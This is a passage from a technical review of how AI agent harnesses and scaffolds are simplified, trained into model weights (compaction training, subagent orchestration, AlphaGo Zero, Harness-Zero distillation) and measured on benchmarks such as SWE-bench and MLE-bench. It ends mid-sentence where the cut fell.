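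The planner was itself a Claude model, so its survival in the harness does not mean that Claude could not plan. The harness supplied the instruction to write an ambitious specification before starting. Similarly, models in 2022 could already write out useful reasoning steps but often needed a prompt to do so.

This is one developer's account of his own company's models, based on few runs that he judged mainly by trying the finished programs. In his examples, the older harness built a game maker and the simplified one built a music program, so the builds are not a controlled comparison. The account makes it plausible that Opus 4.6 absorbed the function of the sprints, but it does not measure the sprints' scaffold gain on the same tasks with both models.

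### Better use of summaries and notes

Anthropic's April post, *Agent Harness Design*, compares models using the same context-management tools. Sonnet 4.5 scored 43% on BrowseComp regardless of its compaction budget. With the same setup, Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84%. The newer models may also have been better at searching, so the difference in scores does not measure summary quality alone. But Sonnet's flat score shows that letting a model continue after a summary helps little if the model cannot use the opportunity.

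Anthropic also gave models a memory folder where they could save notes and read them later. This raised Sonnet 4.5's score on BrowseComp-Plus, a related benchmark, from 60.4% to 67.2%.

Two models playing the video game *Pokémon* used the same kind of notes folder very differently. After 14,000 steps, the older Sonnet 3.5 had got no further than the second town. It had written 31 files, including two with almost the same facts about caterpillar Pokémon, and much of what it recorded was dialogue from characters in the game. After the same number of steps, Opus 4.6 had ten files sorted into directories and had won three gym badges, which mark progress through the game. One file contained lessons from its failures, such as which opponent to defeat before it could put the player's Pokémon to sleep and which wall had no opening.

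Opus 4.6 was better at choosing what to write down, but the notes themselves stayed in files outside its weights.

### Training a model to summarise its own work

In November 2025, OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* introduced the company's first model "natively trained" to work across several context windows through compaction. OpenAI said the model could work on one assignment for more than 24 hours, but The Decoder noted that the company gave no details of the tasks behind that claim.

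*Training Composer for longer horizons*, by Cassano and Rush, gives a fuller account of how Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, trains its Composer model. The harness pauses the model at a fixed context length and prompts it for a summary. The model then continues from the summary and a short record of its plan and remaining tasks. During training, the final reward applies to every token the model wrote, including the summaries, which favours summaries that lead to successful work.

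Cassano and Rush compared this with a carefully tuned prompt, thousands of tokens long, that listed what a summary should preserve. The trained model needed little more than a request to summarise the conversation. Its summaries averaged about 1,000 tokens, against more than 5,000 with the long prompt, and compaction caused half as much error on Cursor's own benchmark. This is a fairly clear case of absorption, because training replaced most of the instructions about what to keep. The harness still determined when the model summarised.

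In one test, an early version of Composer worked for 170 turns to make the video game *Doom* run on an unusual simulated processor. It reduced more than 100,000 tokens of history to a summary of about 1,000. The summary listed the changes the model had made and why, a remaining crash that occurred before the game drew a picture, and suggestions for finding the cause. The model eventually solved the problem.

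### One method in full: CompactionRL

Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *CompactionRL*, used a similar reward and tested which parts of the training mattered. They first measured how much a summary can affect the work that follows it, using SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source software. The model GLM-4.7-Flash did the coding while different models wrote the summaries. It solved 50.5% of the problems with its own summaries, and 49.0% and 55.5% with those of two other models.

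Their training procedure works like this:

1. The model works on a coding task in a window of 64,000 or 80,000 tokens, depending on the model.
2. When fewer than 10,240 tokens of space remain, the software asks for a summary of the goal, completed actions, important observations, unresolved errors and likely next steps.
3. The software builds a new context from the original system instructions, the summary and usually the last two turns, each of which is a model response and its result. The model then continues.
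4. This can happen up to three times. At the end, the whole run receives one reward based on whether the solution is correct.
5. The reward trains both the model's ordinary work and its summaries.

A second network, called a critic, predicts the eventual reward from each point in the run. A token's advantage depends on whether events after it turned out better or worse than the critic predicted. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek instead calculated advantages by comparing a group of responses.

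Compaction divides a run into segments, which the software trains on separately. If it simply put the final reward at the end of every segment, an early summary would look as though it had led immediately to success, even if hours of further work came between them. Li and colleagues therefore reduce the advantage in earlier segments:

Â = (γλ)^N × A

Here A is the advantage calculated within the segment, and N is the number of tokens the model generated in all later segments. In the experiments, the discount factor γ is 1 and λ is slightly below 1. If λ were 0.9999 and 20,000 tokens came later, the multiplier would be about 0.14. This approximation lets the software process the segments in parallel.

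The training also gives every token equal weight. If it averaged the results by segment, a short summary could count as much as a long stretch of coding, and runs with more compactions would have more influence. For the larger model, GLM-4.5-Air, removing the equal weighting lowered the SWE-bench score from 66.4% to 60.0%, while removing the correction for later segments instead lowered it to 63.0%.

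The table gives the percentage of tasks solved. Terminal-Bench 2.0 consists of difficult tasks that an agent carries out through a command line.

| Training and test conditions | Flash, SWE-bench | Flash, Terminal-Bench | Air, SWE-bench | Air, Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, no compaction | 47.3 | 14.6 | 57.8 | 18.0 |
| Before training, with compaction | 50.5 | 13.5 | 59.8 | 21.3 |
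| Trained and tested without compaction | 52.5 | 16.9 | 58.3 | 20.2 |
| Trained without compaction, tested with it | 48.2 | 12.4 | 62.5 | 23.6 |
| Trained with compaction, but not on summaries | 54.5 | 12.4 | 64.5 | 21.7 |
| Full CompactionRL | 56.0 | 20.2 | 66.4 | 26.2 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning improved Flash, but the trained model did worse when the harness compacted its history. Training on the summaries helped in all four columns. The gain on SWE-bench was under two points, or about three or four problems in the sample of 200, so the gain on Terminal-Bench is better evidence that this training helps.

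Another comparison suggests that the model learned to work with compaction more than to do without it. Li and colleagues also tested Air with a window of 160,000 tokens and no compaction. Before training, it scored 59.5% on SWE-bench with the long window and 59.8% with compaction. CompactionRL raised these scores to 61.8% and 66.4%. Compaction's advantage grew from 0.3 points to 4.6 on SWE-bench, and from 0.7 to 2.0 on Terminal-Bench. The compacted runs could use more tokens in total, but this was also true before training. By the test for absorption, this advantage should have fallen towards zero if the model had learned to do without compaction.

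### A more direct signal for summaries

It is hard to tell from a single reward at the end of a long run which summary caused a failure. *RECAP* (Jiang, Brbic and Moor, 2026) therefore adds a direct measure of what a summary loses, by comparing the model's next-token probabilities given the summary with those given the full history. For example, if a summary omits that a command has already failed, the model might give a high probability to trying the command again, whereas with the full history it would give that a low probability.

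The method measures this difference, adds it up over the model's actions until the next compaction, and penalises summaries that produce a large total. It also trains the model to act after a summary as it would with the full history.

Jiang and colleagues tested this on a Qwen3.5 model with 4 billion parameters. For all the trained versions, they used reinforcement learning with a reward for success on the task.

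| Training | Window | BrowseComp-Plus | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32,000 tokens, with compaction | 40.7% | 45.8% |
| Task reward only | 32,000 tokens, with compaction | 58.2% | 46.8% |
| RECAP | 32,000 tokens, with compaction | 62.8% | 51.1% |
| Task reward only | 128,000 tokens, no compaction | 63.8% | 55.5% |

With a quarter of the context window, RECAP scored nearly as well on BrowseComp-Plus as the model trained with the full history, but it was still more than four points behind on SWE-bench. The model trained without compaction did considerably worse when a smaller window forced it to compact.

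On its own, penalising poor summaries reduced the BrowseComp-Plus score to 56.7%, while training only the later actions raised it to 60.3%. Combining the two worked best. Learning to continue from an incomplete summary therefore seems to matter as much as learning to write a good one.

### Training a model to delegate

An agent can also save space in its context window by giving part of a job to a subagent, a separate model call with its own window. The subagent can read dozens of pages and return only its findings. Anthropic reports that letting Opus 4.6 start subagents raised its BrowseComp result by 2.8% over its best single-agent runs.

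Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, trained its K2.5 model to delegate. *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) describes an orchestrator that decides whether to create subagents and what to assign them. Only the orchestrator learns. The subagents are fixed copies from earlier in the model's training, and the orchestrator receives their answers much as it would receive search results. This setup avoids having to separate failures caused by bad delegation from those caused by a subagent's own mistakes while both are changing.

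The reward is

r = λ₁ r_parallel + λ₂ r_finish + r_perf

The first term rewards creating subagents, because without it the orchestrator tended to end up doing everything itself. That reward alone could encourage it to create many useless subagents, so the second term rewards subtasks that the subagents complete. The last term measures success on the whole task. The first two terms fade to zero during training, leaving only the last.

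The Kimi Team also limits the number of "critical steps", which count only the longest branch when subagents work in parallel. Suppose the orchestrator takes one step to start three subagents, which need 10, 12 and 30 steps. That uses 31 critical steps, although the agents take 53 steps in total. Dividing the same work into branches of 17, 17 and 18 steps would use only 19 critical steps. Creating more subagents therefore helps only if it shortens the longest branch.

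Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2.5 on tasks too large for one agent to finish easily within its limits, such as searching many independent sources. The training prompts did not tell the model to work in parallel. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5* announcement says the resulting system can use up to 100 subagents without predefined roles.

On BrowseComp, K2.5 scored 60.6% as a single agent and 78.4% with subagents. But a single agent reached 74.9% when the harness discarded its accumulated history as the context filled up. This much simpler scaffold therefore produced most of the 17.8-point gain. On WideSearch, which tests how completely and accurately an agent collects many items, subagents raised the score from 72.7% to 79.0% and reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times faster.

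These comparisons show that using subagents helps, but not how much of the benefit came from training the orchestrator. They also do not control for total computation, because counting critical steps leaves out most of the parallel work. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, found only one public industrial case that disclosed training an orchestrator with reinforcement learning, *Kimi K2.5*.

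### Do scaffolds shrink or move?

McAteer expects models to keep absorbing the harness's functions and engineers to keep deleting the parts that are no longer needed. The removal of context resets and sprints fits this prediction, as does Cursor's replacement of a long summarisation prompt with a short request. He thinks the remaining parts will mainly help people direct their attention.

Rajasekaran draws a different conclusion from his own deletions. He argues that as models improve, the useful combinations of model and harness move to harder tasks rather than becoming fewer. While removing the sprints, for example, he added instructions on how to build AI agents into the finished applications, because Claude's training data contained little about this.

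McAteer's history of coding agents also gives some support to this view. In early 2023, AutoGPT and BabyAGI ran models in unsupervised loops, but the models were too unreliable and errors accumulated. Developers of coding assistants then gave control of the loop back to people. In 2025, Claude Code successfully returned much of that control to the model. A better model had made an old kind of scaffold useful, just as later Claude models made a larger compaction budget useful.

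For a fixed task, the evidence favours McAteer. Once a model can do the work reliably, extra planning, checking or division into stages mostly adds overhead. The claim that scaffolds move is about the hardest tasks people attempt, and it is difficult to disprove because people can always try a harder one. But CompactionRL gives it some support even on fixed benchmarks, since training made compaction more useful to the model.

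## Which training methods transfer a scaffold into weights, and when do they fail?

CompactionRL and RECAP train a model to work better inside a scaffold that stays in place. Other methods try to make the scaffold unnecessary. A scaffold A around a model M makes a stronger system, A[M], and developers train a student S on that system's outputs so that S can do as well alone. In the simplest version, training adjusts the student's weights to maximise

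Σ ln p_S(y | x)

where x is a task and y is what A[M] produced for it. The student can be a copy of M, a fresh model of the same size or a larger one. The main methods differ in what help the teacher gets and what the student copies:

| Method | Help the teacher gets | What the student learns to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Expert iteration | A search through possible moves or solutions | The choices that the search favoured |
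| Context distillation | Instructions or other text in the prompt | The same responses without that text |
| System 2 distillation | Intermediate steps, often over several model calls | The final answer alone |
| Trace distillation | Any scaffold | The written record of the whole run |
| Harness distillation with a reviewer | Corrections to each action | The corrected actions |

### Expert iteration in AlphaGo Zero

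A board game provides one of the clearest examples. In 2017, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, described AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go from the rules alone. Its neural network takes in a position and produces a probability p for each move and an estimate v of who will win. The network starts with random weights, and training repeats this loop:

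1. In each position, run a tree search guided by the network. Each simulation follows promising moves to a new position, has the network evaluate it, and updates the average value of the moves that led there. In the first training run, each search used 1,600 simulations.
2. Turn the number of visits to each move into a probability π, and use these probabilities to choose the move.
3. Finish the game and record the winner z as +1 or −1.
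4. Train the network to bring p closer to π and v closer to z.
5. Put the improved network into the search and play more games.

The loss that training minimises is

l = (z − v)² − Σ π_a ln p_a + c‖θ‖²

where a runs over the possible moves and θ stands for the weights. The last term discourages large weights. Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the search visits them 400, 1,120 and 80 times. If the targets are proportional to the visits, they are 0.25, 0.70 and 0.05, so the network learns to favour the second move before any search begins.

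Silver and colleagues compared players on the Elo scale, on which a 200-point lead corresponds to winning about 75% of games:

| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | 3,055 |
| AlphaGo Fan, with its own search | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee, with its own search | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network with search | 5,185 |

AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015, ran on 176 graphics processors in this comparison. AlphaGo Zero's network, playing its most probable move without search, was only 89 Elo points behind. By the standard Elo formula, it would win about three games in eight against AlphaGo Fan. The network had therefore absorbed much of what search did for the earlier program.

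But search still added 2,130 points to the new network, so AlphaGo Zero is far from passing the test for absorption, which requires the gain from search to fall towards zero. A better network also makes the search better, so the search results that the network is trained to match keep improving too.

Training a model on its scaffold's output works only if the scaffold usually improves on the model's first answer. In Go, search improved on the network's first choice of move, and the rules determined the winner exactly. When GPT-4 critiqued its own graph colourings, its answers got worse, so training on the results would have made the model worse. To avoid this, STaR checks the final answers and trains the model only on reasoning that led to correct ones.

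### Removing the prompt and the written steps

Context distillation moves the effect of a prompt into the weights. The teacher is a model with some text c in its context, and the student is usually the same model without it. Training reduces the difference between

p_M(y | c, x) and p_S(y | x)

over many inputs x. If c tells the model to give temperatures in Celsius, for example, the student sees questions about the weather paired with answers in Celsius, but never sees the instruction. This suits stable instructions about behaviour. It is a poor way to supply today's weather, because that would require new training every day, and the student can only learn the parts of c that affect the training responses.

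System 2 distillation trains a model to answer without first writing intermediate text. The name comes from psychology, where System 1 is fast, automatic judgement and System 2 is deliberate reasoning. The procedure runs a multi-step method on questions without known answers, keeps the answers that come out consistently, and fine-tunes the same model to give them without the steps.

Researchers tried this on the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. In two small reasoning tasks, the teacher rephrased the question, then answered it in a second call. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

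| Task | Direct answer | Two-call method | Direct answer after distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join the last letters of two or more words | 30.0 | 44.5 | 98.0 |
| Track a coin through several possible flips | 56.1 | 77.2 | 75.7 |

The student could beat its teacher on the first task because the filter removed many of the teacher's mistakes. Some of the gain came from practice on the task, since training on the model's own direct answers, filtered the same way, reached 69.5%. The method also worked for a scaffold that judged pairs of chatbot responses by listing criteria, scoring the responses on each criterion separately and combining the scores. After distillation, the model gave its verdict in four tokens and agreed with human judges more often than the scaffold did.

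Distillation failed on GSM8K word problems. The training set contained 7,461 questions, each paired with the most common answer from ten chain-of-thought attempts, but the distilled model still did poorly when it had to answer directly. Only 57% of the training answers were right, so bad data could partly explain the failure.

*Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on multiplication problems and found a similar failure, which bad data can't explain. When the model had to answer directly, it began to struggle at three-digit by three-digit products and failed completely on larger ones. Its accuracy was nearly perfect when it wrote out the steps.

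Removing the steps gradually can avoid this failure, as it did for the GPT-2 model that learned nine-digit multiplication. Gai and colleagues cite a proof by Tsilivis and colleagues that a similar gradual method can teach a model to compute certain parities (whether the number of 1s among a few selected bits is odd) without written steps. System 2 distillation removes all the steps at once, which may be too abrupt for problems like those in GSM8K.

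### Distilling an agent's harness

An agent's harness is harder to distil because it changes which actions the model can take. If the harness includes a tool for checking molecules, the records of its runs contain calls to that tool, and a student model trained to copy those records will try to call a tool it doesn't have.

Ye, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Zero*, use a reviewer to get around this problem. Their student was a Qwen3.5 model with 9 billion parameters, running in a minimal harness whose only tool was Bash, a standard command line. The procedure works like this:

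1. Have an AI agent develop a specialised harness for one kind of task by analysing the student's failures. This harness can include tools, code that blocks or changes actions, written guides and stored notes.
2. Rewrite that harness as guidance for a reviewer. For example, code that blocks a risky action becomes a warning to the reviewer when the student proposes such an action.
3. Let the student attempt training tasks in the minimal harness. Before each response takes effect, the reviewer either accepts it or replaces it with the smallest correction that the student could carry out through Bash.
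4. Fine-tune the student on the accepted and corrected responses, leaving out the reviewer's comments.
5. Remove the reviewer and the specialised harness.

For instance, if the student writes a message ending its work too early, the reviewer can replace that message with code that checks the work. The code and its result then become part of the training example. The reviewer, GPT-5.6 Sol, had no access to hidden answers or test results.

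Ye and colleagues tested the method on editing spreadsheets (SpreadsheetBench), operating simulated apps (AppWorld) and predicting which chemicals react to form a given product (USPTO). The table gives success rates as percentages.

| Model and harness | SpreadsheetBench | AppWorld | USPTO | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, minimal harness | 31.0 | 26.8 | 12.0 | 23.3 |
| Original model, specialised harness | 39.0 | 48.2 | 38.0 | 41.7 |
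| Three distilled models, one per domain, minimal harness | 44.0 | 58.9 | 30.0 | 44.3 |
| One distilled model for all domains, minimal harness | 47.0 | 39.3 | 21.0 | 35.8 |

The three separately trained models improved on the original by 21 points on average. Their lead over the original with specialised harnesses is less secure, because it is only 2.6 points and comes from single runs on small test sets. The single model trained for all three domains also beat the original on every test, but on average it did worse than the original with those harnesses.

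The method worked best where the harness mainly supplied a procedure, such as inspecting a spreadsheet before editing it and checking the saved file afterwards. On the chemistry tasks, where the harness also supplied knowledge about reactions and code for generating candidates, the distilled model stayed 8 points behind. Distillation reduced token use in every domain. In chemistry, the average input fell from 118,100 tokens to 15,400 because it no longer included long guides and tool descriptions.

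Ye and colleagues tested which behaviours had moved into the weights. They identified 28 kinds of behaviour and, for each one, selected tasks where the original model showed it only with the specialised harness. In the minimal harness, the distilled models showed the behaviour in an average of 82.3% of these cases. The distilled models checked molecules with a chemistry program in all 60 cases selected for that behaviour, but fetched every page of a list of results in only 21 of 53.

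Another experiment changed only the source of the training examples and kept the student, the 500 chemistry training tasks and the training recipe fixed. The original model scored 12% on the test. In the table, "teacher" means GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Source of the training examples | Success on the training tasks | Student's test score |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher in the minimal harness | 52.0% | 12% |
| Teacher in the specialised harness | 62.0% | 3% |
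| Student in the specialised harness | 39.4% | 12% |
| Student corrected by a reviewer without guidance | 44.2% | 11% |
| Student corrected by a reviewer who knew the answers | 98.6% | 15% |
| Student corrected by a reviewer with guidance from the harness | 59.4% | 30% |

The student trained on the teacher's runs in the specialised harness did worst because it kept calling tools that weren't available until it ran out of turns. Training on the teacher's runs in the minimal harness avoided this problem but didn't help either. Ye and colleagues think some of the teacher's reasoning was beyond the student, and that the teacher rarely got into the kinds of trouble the student needed to learn to recover from. A reviewer with access to the answers produced almost perfect examples, but the student learned shortcuts from them that it couldn't use on new problems.

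The same strong model reviewed the student with and without the harness's guidance, so the difference between 11% and 30% comes from that guidance. But the method still needs a capable reviewer, because Ye and colleagues found that a weaker one could do harm. The method also leaves Bash and the chemistry program outside the weights, and it can't easily transfer functions that the student doesn't carry out through its own responses, such as context management.

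Training a model inside a harness does not by itself make the harness unnecessary. In a test of classifying Chinese criminal charges, Hebbar and colleagues first revised the harness until accuracy levelled off at 50.0%. They then trained the weights, which raised accuracy to 70.1% with the harness still in use. Ye and colleagues cite a study of coding agents by Le and colleagues, in which changing the harness at test time affected performance more than the training method did. Training across several harnesses didn't improve performance in a minimal harness the model hadn't seen.

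### Same-size students on brackets and Sokoban

Gai and colleagues asked whether a student could fail because it is too small to perform a scaffold's computation. They used small tasks so they could train every model from scratch and check every answer. The base model was a two-layer network with about 680,000 parameters.

One task was to write strings of 64 brackets of four types, with every bracket correctly closed. The other was to solve Sokoban puzzles, in which a player pushes a box to a target on a five-by-five grid. The researchers tested each model on familiar and unfamiliar problems. The unfamiliar strings reversed the frequencies of the bracket types, and the unfamiliar puzzles tended to have longer solutions.

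One scaffold used backtracking on both tasks. After the model proposed a step a from a partial solution s, the scaffold took it back with probability

max(ε, 1 − V(s, a) / V(s))

V is the model's chance of reaching a valid solution from that point, and ε is a minimum probability. If the chance is 60% before a step and 15% after it, the scaffold undoes the step with probability 1 − 0.15/0.60, or 75%.

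The other scaffold solved Sokoban with A* search, a standard method for finding short routes. A* repeatedly examines the position with the lowest sum of moves made so far and estimated moves remaining. The model picked the two most promising moves from each position. This system solved 99% of familiar puzzles and 98% of unfamiliar ones.

The students learned from written traces of these runs, including the backtracking steps or the full search log. Students trained from scratch did worse than the base model, while those that began as copies of it ended up close to where they started, well below the teacher. Using twenty times as many traces, training for longer and mixing in ordinary solutions did not close the gap.

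### Larger students, simpler scaffolds and longer traces

Gai and colleagues then varied the student's size while keeping the traces the same. Larger students did better in every setting. With backtracking, the largest students outperformed their Sokoban teacher on both familiar and unfamiliar puzzles. With A* search, the gap between student and teacher shrank from 65 points to 13, but no student matched the teacher.

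They also tried a simpler scaffold for the bracket task, which deleted the last four brackets whenever a checker found a mistake and had the model write them again. The student learned to write a special token to backtrack, and software then deleted the brackets. The table gives the percentage of valid strings. The student was trained on a mixture that included some unfamiliar frequencies.

| System | Familiar frequencies | Reversed frequencies |
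|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 94.7 | 65.0 |
| Base model, scaffold and perfect checker | 99.6 | 87.3 |
| Student using its own backtracking token | 97.0 | 67.7 |

Gai and colleagues conclude that a same-size student can match this simpler teacher on familiar frequencies. But the base model had little room to improve on those, and on reversed frequencies the student gained less than 3 of a possible 22 points. These results are weak evidence that simplifying a scaffold makes it fully transferable.

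A test of longer reasoning used arithmetic in which every result is replaced by its remainder after division by 11. For (7 + 8) × 3, 7 + 8 gives 15, which becomes 4, and then 4 × 3 gives 12, which becomes 1. Models were trained to write only some of the steps in problems with 20 operations. A scaffold sampled 16 candidates for each next step and used a perfect checker to find a valid one.

With the scaffold, accuracy was high however many steps the model had learned to write. Without it, accuracy jumped between 18 and 19 steps, and only models that wrote 19 or 20 steps matched the scaffold. Longer reasoning removed the difference here by including almost all of the computation. This experiment compared the same trained model with and without a scaffold, so it gives more evidence about the effect of having room to write out steps than about distillation.

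### The same gap in competition mathematics

Gai and colleagues found a similar pattern with Qwen3-1.7B, a pretrained model with 1.7 billion parameters, on competition mathematics. Their scaffold, called Branching, arranges model calls in a tree. The calls at the bottom each attempt the problem, and each call above them reads several solutions and writes a new one. A tree with four branches at each of three levels uses

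1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 calls

The model solved about 31% of the test problems in one attempt and 43.6% with the 85-call scaffold. A student of the same size, trained to write out the attempts and the final solution in one response, recovered most of the benefit of small trees but levelled off at about 36% as the trees grew. Its performance collapsed with three-level trees.

The researchers first tried giving the student more capacity to change. They were using LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. Adding more of these weights, by raising the LoRA rank, improved the score by only 2.2 points. Training all the original weights didn't close the gap either.

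A student with 4 billion parameters overtook the teacher, but a model of that size is usually better at mathematics than a smaller one even before distillation. The result shows that a larger model can replace a smaller one plus a scaffold, but not how much of the scaffold's method the larger model learned.

Some traces are too long to train on. QED-Nano, a 4-billion-parameter model for writing proofs, scored 40.0% on a set of Olympiad problems without a scaffold and 56.9% with one that used about 22 times as many tokens. Each run of that scaffold takes about 1.5 million tokens. Gai and colleagues tried smaller Branching trees with this model, but trees of five to seven calls brought no clear gain. A tree of 40 calls did help, but its trace was about 1.4 million tokens, and the model's context window holds only 262,000.

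### A search on a small graph

Gai and colleagues also prove that, if a standard assumption in computer science is true, some scaffolds can do things that a certain class of student can't. The proof uses directed reachability, the problem of deciding whether one-way links in a graph lead from a starting point to a target.

Consider a graph with six points and five links:

s → a, s → b, b → c, c → d, d → t

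The scaffold asks the model only one kind of question, which is whether there is a link from one given point to another. The model can answer by looking up one entry in a table. The scaffold keeps a list of the points it has reached, and from each newly reached point it asks about every point not yet on the list:

| Search from | Lookups | New points reached |
|---|---|---|
| s | 5 | a, b |
| a and b | 6 | c |
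| c | 2 | d |
| d | 1 | t |

After 14 lookups, the scaffold finds that t is reachable. Removing the link c → d stops the search at c and changes the answer to no, although every other lookup gives the same result. The difficulty is in combining the lookups. For N points, this method needs at most N² lookups and memory proportional to N.

A student without the scaffold receives the whole table of links and has to give the answer itself. The proof that some students can't always do this has four steps:

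1. A transformer, the kind of network used in language models, has a fixed number of layers. Under standard assumptions about numerical precision, a circuit with a fixed number of layers can do whatever it does, and the number of gates grows only polynomially with the length of the input. Problems that such circuits can solve form the class TC⁰.
2. Letting the student write a short trace doesn't help if the length of the trace grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. There are then few enough possible traces for a circuit to check all of them side by side. With two symbols and an input of length 1,023, for example, a trace of ten symbols can take only 1,024 forms. Checking them all adds just two layers to the circuit.
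3. Reachability is among the hardest problems in a class called NL. These are problems that a computer can solve with very little memory if it can guess each step correctly. For reachability, it can guess the next point on the path and remember only its current position and a step count. Very simple circuits can translate every other problem in NL into a question about reachability.
4. If the student could solve reachability on every graph, reachability would therefore be in TC⁰, and so would everything else in NL. Most computer scientists believe that NL is not contained in TC⁰. If they are right, no such student exists.

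### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem assumes that NL is not contained in TC⁰, which nobody has proved. Even if that is true, the theorem is about all graphs of every size, so it doesn't rule out a student that solves the six-point example, every graph up to some fixed size, or most graphs used in practice.

The limit on the trace's length is also severe. A trace that grows logarithmically gains only a fixed number of tokens each time the input doubles in length, while current reasoning models often write thousands of tokens. A student with a long enough trace could write down the points it has reached and carry out the search itself, but Gai and colleagues don't identify how long the trace must be.

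The theorem explains less about the experiments than it might seem to. The Sokoban students wrote out entire searches, so they were not limited to short traces. A larger student with a fixed number of layers is still in the class the theorem covers, so the theorem does not predict that a student with 4 billion parameters would succeed where one with 1.7 billion had failed. Larger models can do more on problems of limited size, which plausibly explains the results, but the theorem does not prove this.

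The theorem also doesn't establish what training will achieve, because a student's weights might be able to represent a computation that fine-tuning never finds. Gai and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's traces and acknowledge that their conclusion partly depends on the student's capacity being the main obstacle. Reinforcement learning, or training on corrections to the student's own attempts, could give different results.

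In *Harness-Zero*, same-size students matched or beat their specialised harnesses on two of three tests. The students could still run commands and read the results over many turns, so they didn't have to reproduce all of the computation internally. Their harnesses mainly supplied good working habits, which are easier to copy than a large search.

### From a same-size copy to a new generation

These experiments suggest that a new generation of models can absorb a scaffold function that a same-size copy of the old model cannot, though none tests this directly. New models are often larger and can reason at greater length before answering, and both changes helped in Gai and colleagues' experiments. A failed attempt to distil a scaffold into the model it was built around is therefore weak evidence that later models will still need the scaffold.

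The inference is stronger for a fixed set of tasks than for a whole kind of problem. A larger model may solve every Sokoban puzzle on a five-by-five grid without help but still need a search to solve puzzles on a bigger grid.

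## How much do hand-built scaffolds still add to strong models?

If newer models have absorbed the functions of scaffolds, elaborate scaffolds should add little to them. Recent studies seem to disagree about this. In one, a single agent with a few basic tools did at least as well as four specialised systems on the strongest models tested. In another, changing the scaffold moved a strong model's score by 28 percentage points. But some studies changed the tools a model could use, others changed only the code that directed its work, and their baselines differed.

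### A controlled test in machine-learning engineering

In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) studied agents that build machine-learning systems. They used 30 tasks from MLE-bench, which turns past competitions on the website Kaggle into tests for AI agents. One task is to identify individual whales from photographs of their tails. An agent earns a medal if it ranks high enough against the original entrants.

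The researchers rebuilt the usual parts of these scaffolds in a single code base so they could change one part at a time. They ran most tests on GLM 5.2, a large open model, and used the same hardware for every run.

The first test compared models with and without direct access to a coding environment. In the "chat" condition, the model received the task and a summary of the data, and had to write a whole program in one response. The scaffold ran the program and sent back any error. In the other condition, the model could look through the files, run code and fix its own mistakes. Both conditions allowed up to six hours. Access to the coding environment had the largest effect in the study. GLM 5.2 and another large open model, Kimi K3, improved greatly, and even Google's much smaller Gemma 4 31B benefited.

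The second test concerned search. The model made repeated attempts over 24 hours, and the scaffold used one of four rules to choose where each attempt started. It could continue from the latest solution, continue from the best one, or start from scratch every time. The fourth rule, UCB1, gives some priority to solutions that the model has not yet tried to improve. It picks the solution n with the highest value of

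R(n) = rank(n) / (V − 1) + 0.75 √[ln(V + 1) / (C(n) + 1)]

V is the number of solutions so far, and C(n) is the number of follow-up attempts already started from n. The rank runs from 0 for the worst to V − 1 for the best, based on the best score reached by n or by anything built on it. Suppose there are ten solutions. The best has rank 9 and five follow-up attempts, so its value is 1.00 + 0.47 = 1.47. A solution with rank 6 and no follow-up attempts gets 0.67 + 1.16 = 1.83, so the scaffold tries to improve that one next.

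The choice of rule made little difference to an agent's percentile, meaning the share of human entries it beat. The largest gap was 2.7 percentile points (95% confidence interval −1.4 to 6.6), so the data are compatible with no difference.

Brilliantov and colleagues then removed the outer search. In their baseline, called Malena, the model works in one session for the full 24 hours and chooses what to try. The scaffold prompts it to continue if it stops early and provides tools for registering results, running jobs in the background, and checking the hardware and the time left. The table shows how several changes affected the percentage of competitions in which GLM 5.2 won a medal.

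| Change to the scaffold | Change in medal rate, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| UCB1 search instead of independent attempts | +5.3 | −1.1 to 11.8 |
| One long session instead of UCB1 search | +6.6 | 0.4 to 12.9 |
| Long session, encouraged to use subagents | −10.5 | −22.0 to 1.0 |
| Three long sessions in parallel | −3.3 | −14.9 to 8.2 |
| Three parallel sessions that can send each other messages | −22.4 | −33.7 to −10.8 |

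The last three rows compare each change with an ordinary long session on 14 tasks that Kimi K3 could solve and Gemma could not. The parallel sessions shared one machine, so the results are weak evidence about parallel agents that each have their own hardware.

The long session did better than independent attempts mainly because the model chose its final submission better. When each run was scored by its best submission, the long session reached the 71.2nd percentile and the independent attempts reached the 71.0th. The gap widened to 69.3 against 64.2 when runs were scored by the submission that did best on the agent's own validation tests. Brilliantov and colleagues suggest that scores from independent attempts are hard to compare because each attempt designs its own validation test, whereas a model in one long session can use the same test throughout.

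Some small aids still mattered. Removing both the background-job tools and the tool for checking time and hardware lowered the medal rate by 8.9 points (1.7 to 15.9). Removing only the job tools did no harm, so the model seems to need a way to check the time. But it did better when it could decide for itself when to check. Automatic reminders of the time, sent at four points in the run, lowered the medal rate by 10.6 points (3.7 to 17.9), perhaps because they were distracting.

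Adding six aids at once, including subagents, a search tool for pretrained models and the clock, also helped in the shorter, six-hour sessions, raising the medal rate per attempt by 5.0 points (1.5 to 8.4). The finding that further scaffolding adds nothing therefore applies mainly to the long session.

### Malena against four specialised systems

Brilliantov and colleagues also ran four published scaffolds with the same models, hardware and 24-hour limit. MLEvolve searches a tree of candidate programs, with a separate model call for each step. Arbor keeps a tree of ideas and sends agents to test them. AiScientist coordinates its work through shared files and can start subagents. ScienceFlow can run several exploratory workers at once. The table shows Malena's medal rate and its lead over each scaffold in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets. A negative lead means the other scaffold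 did better.

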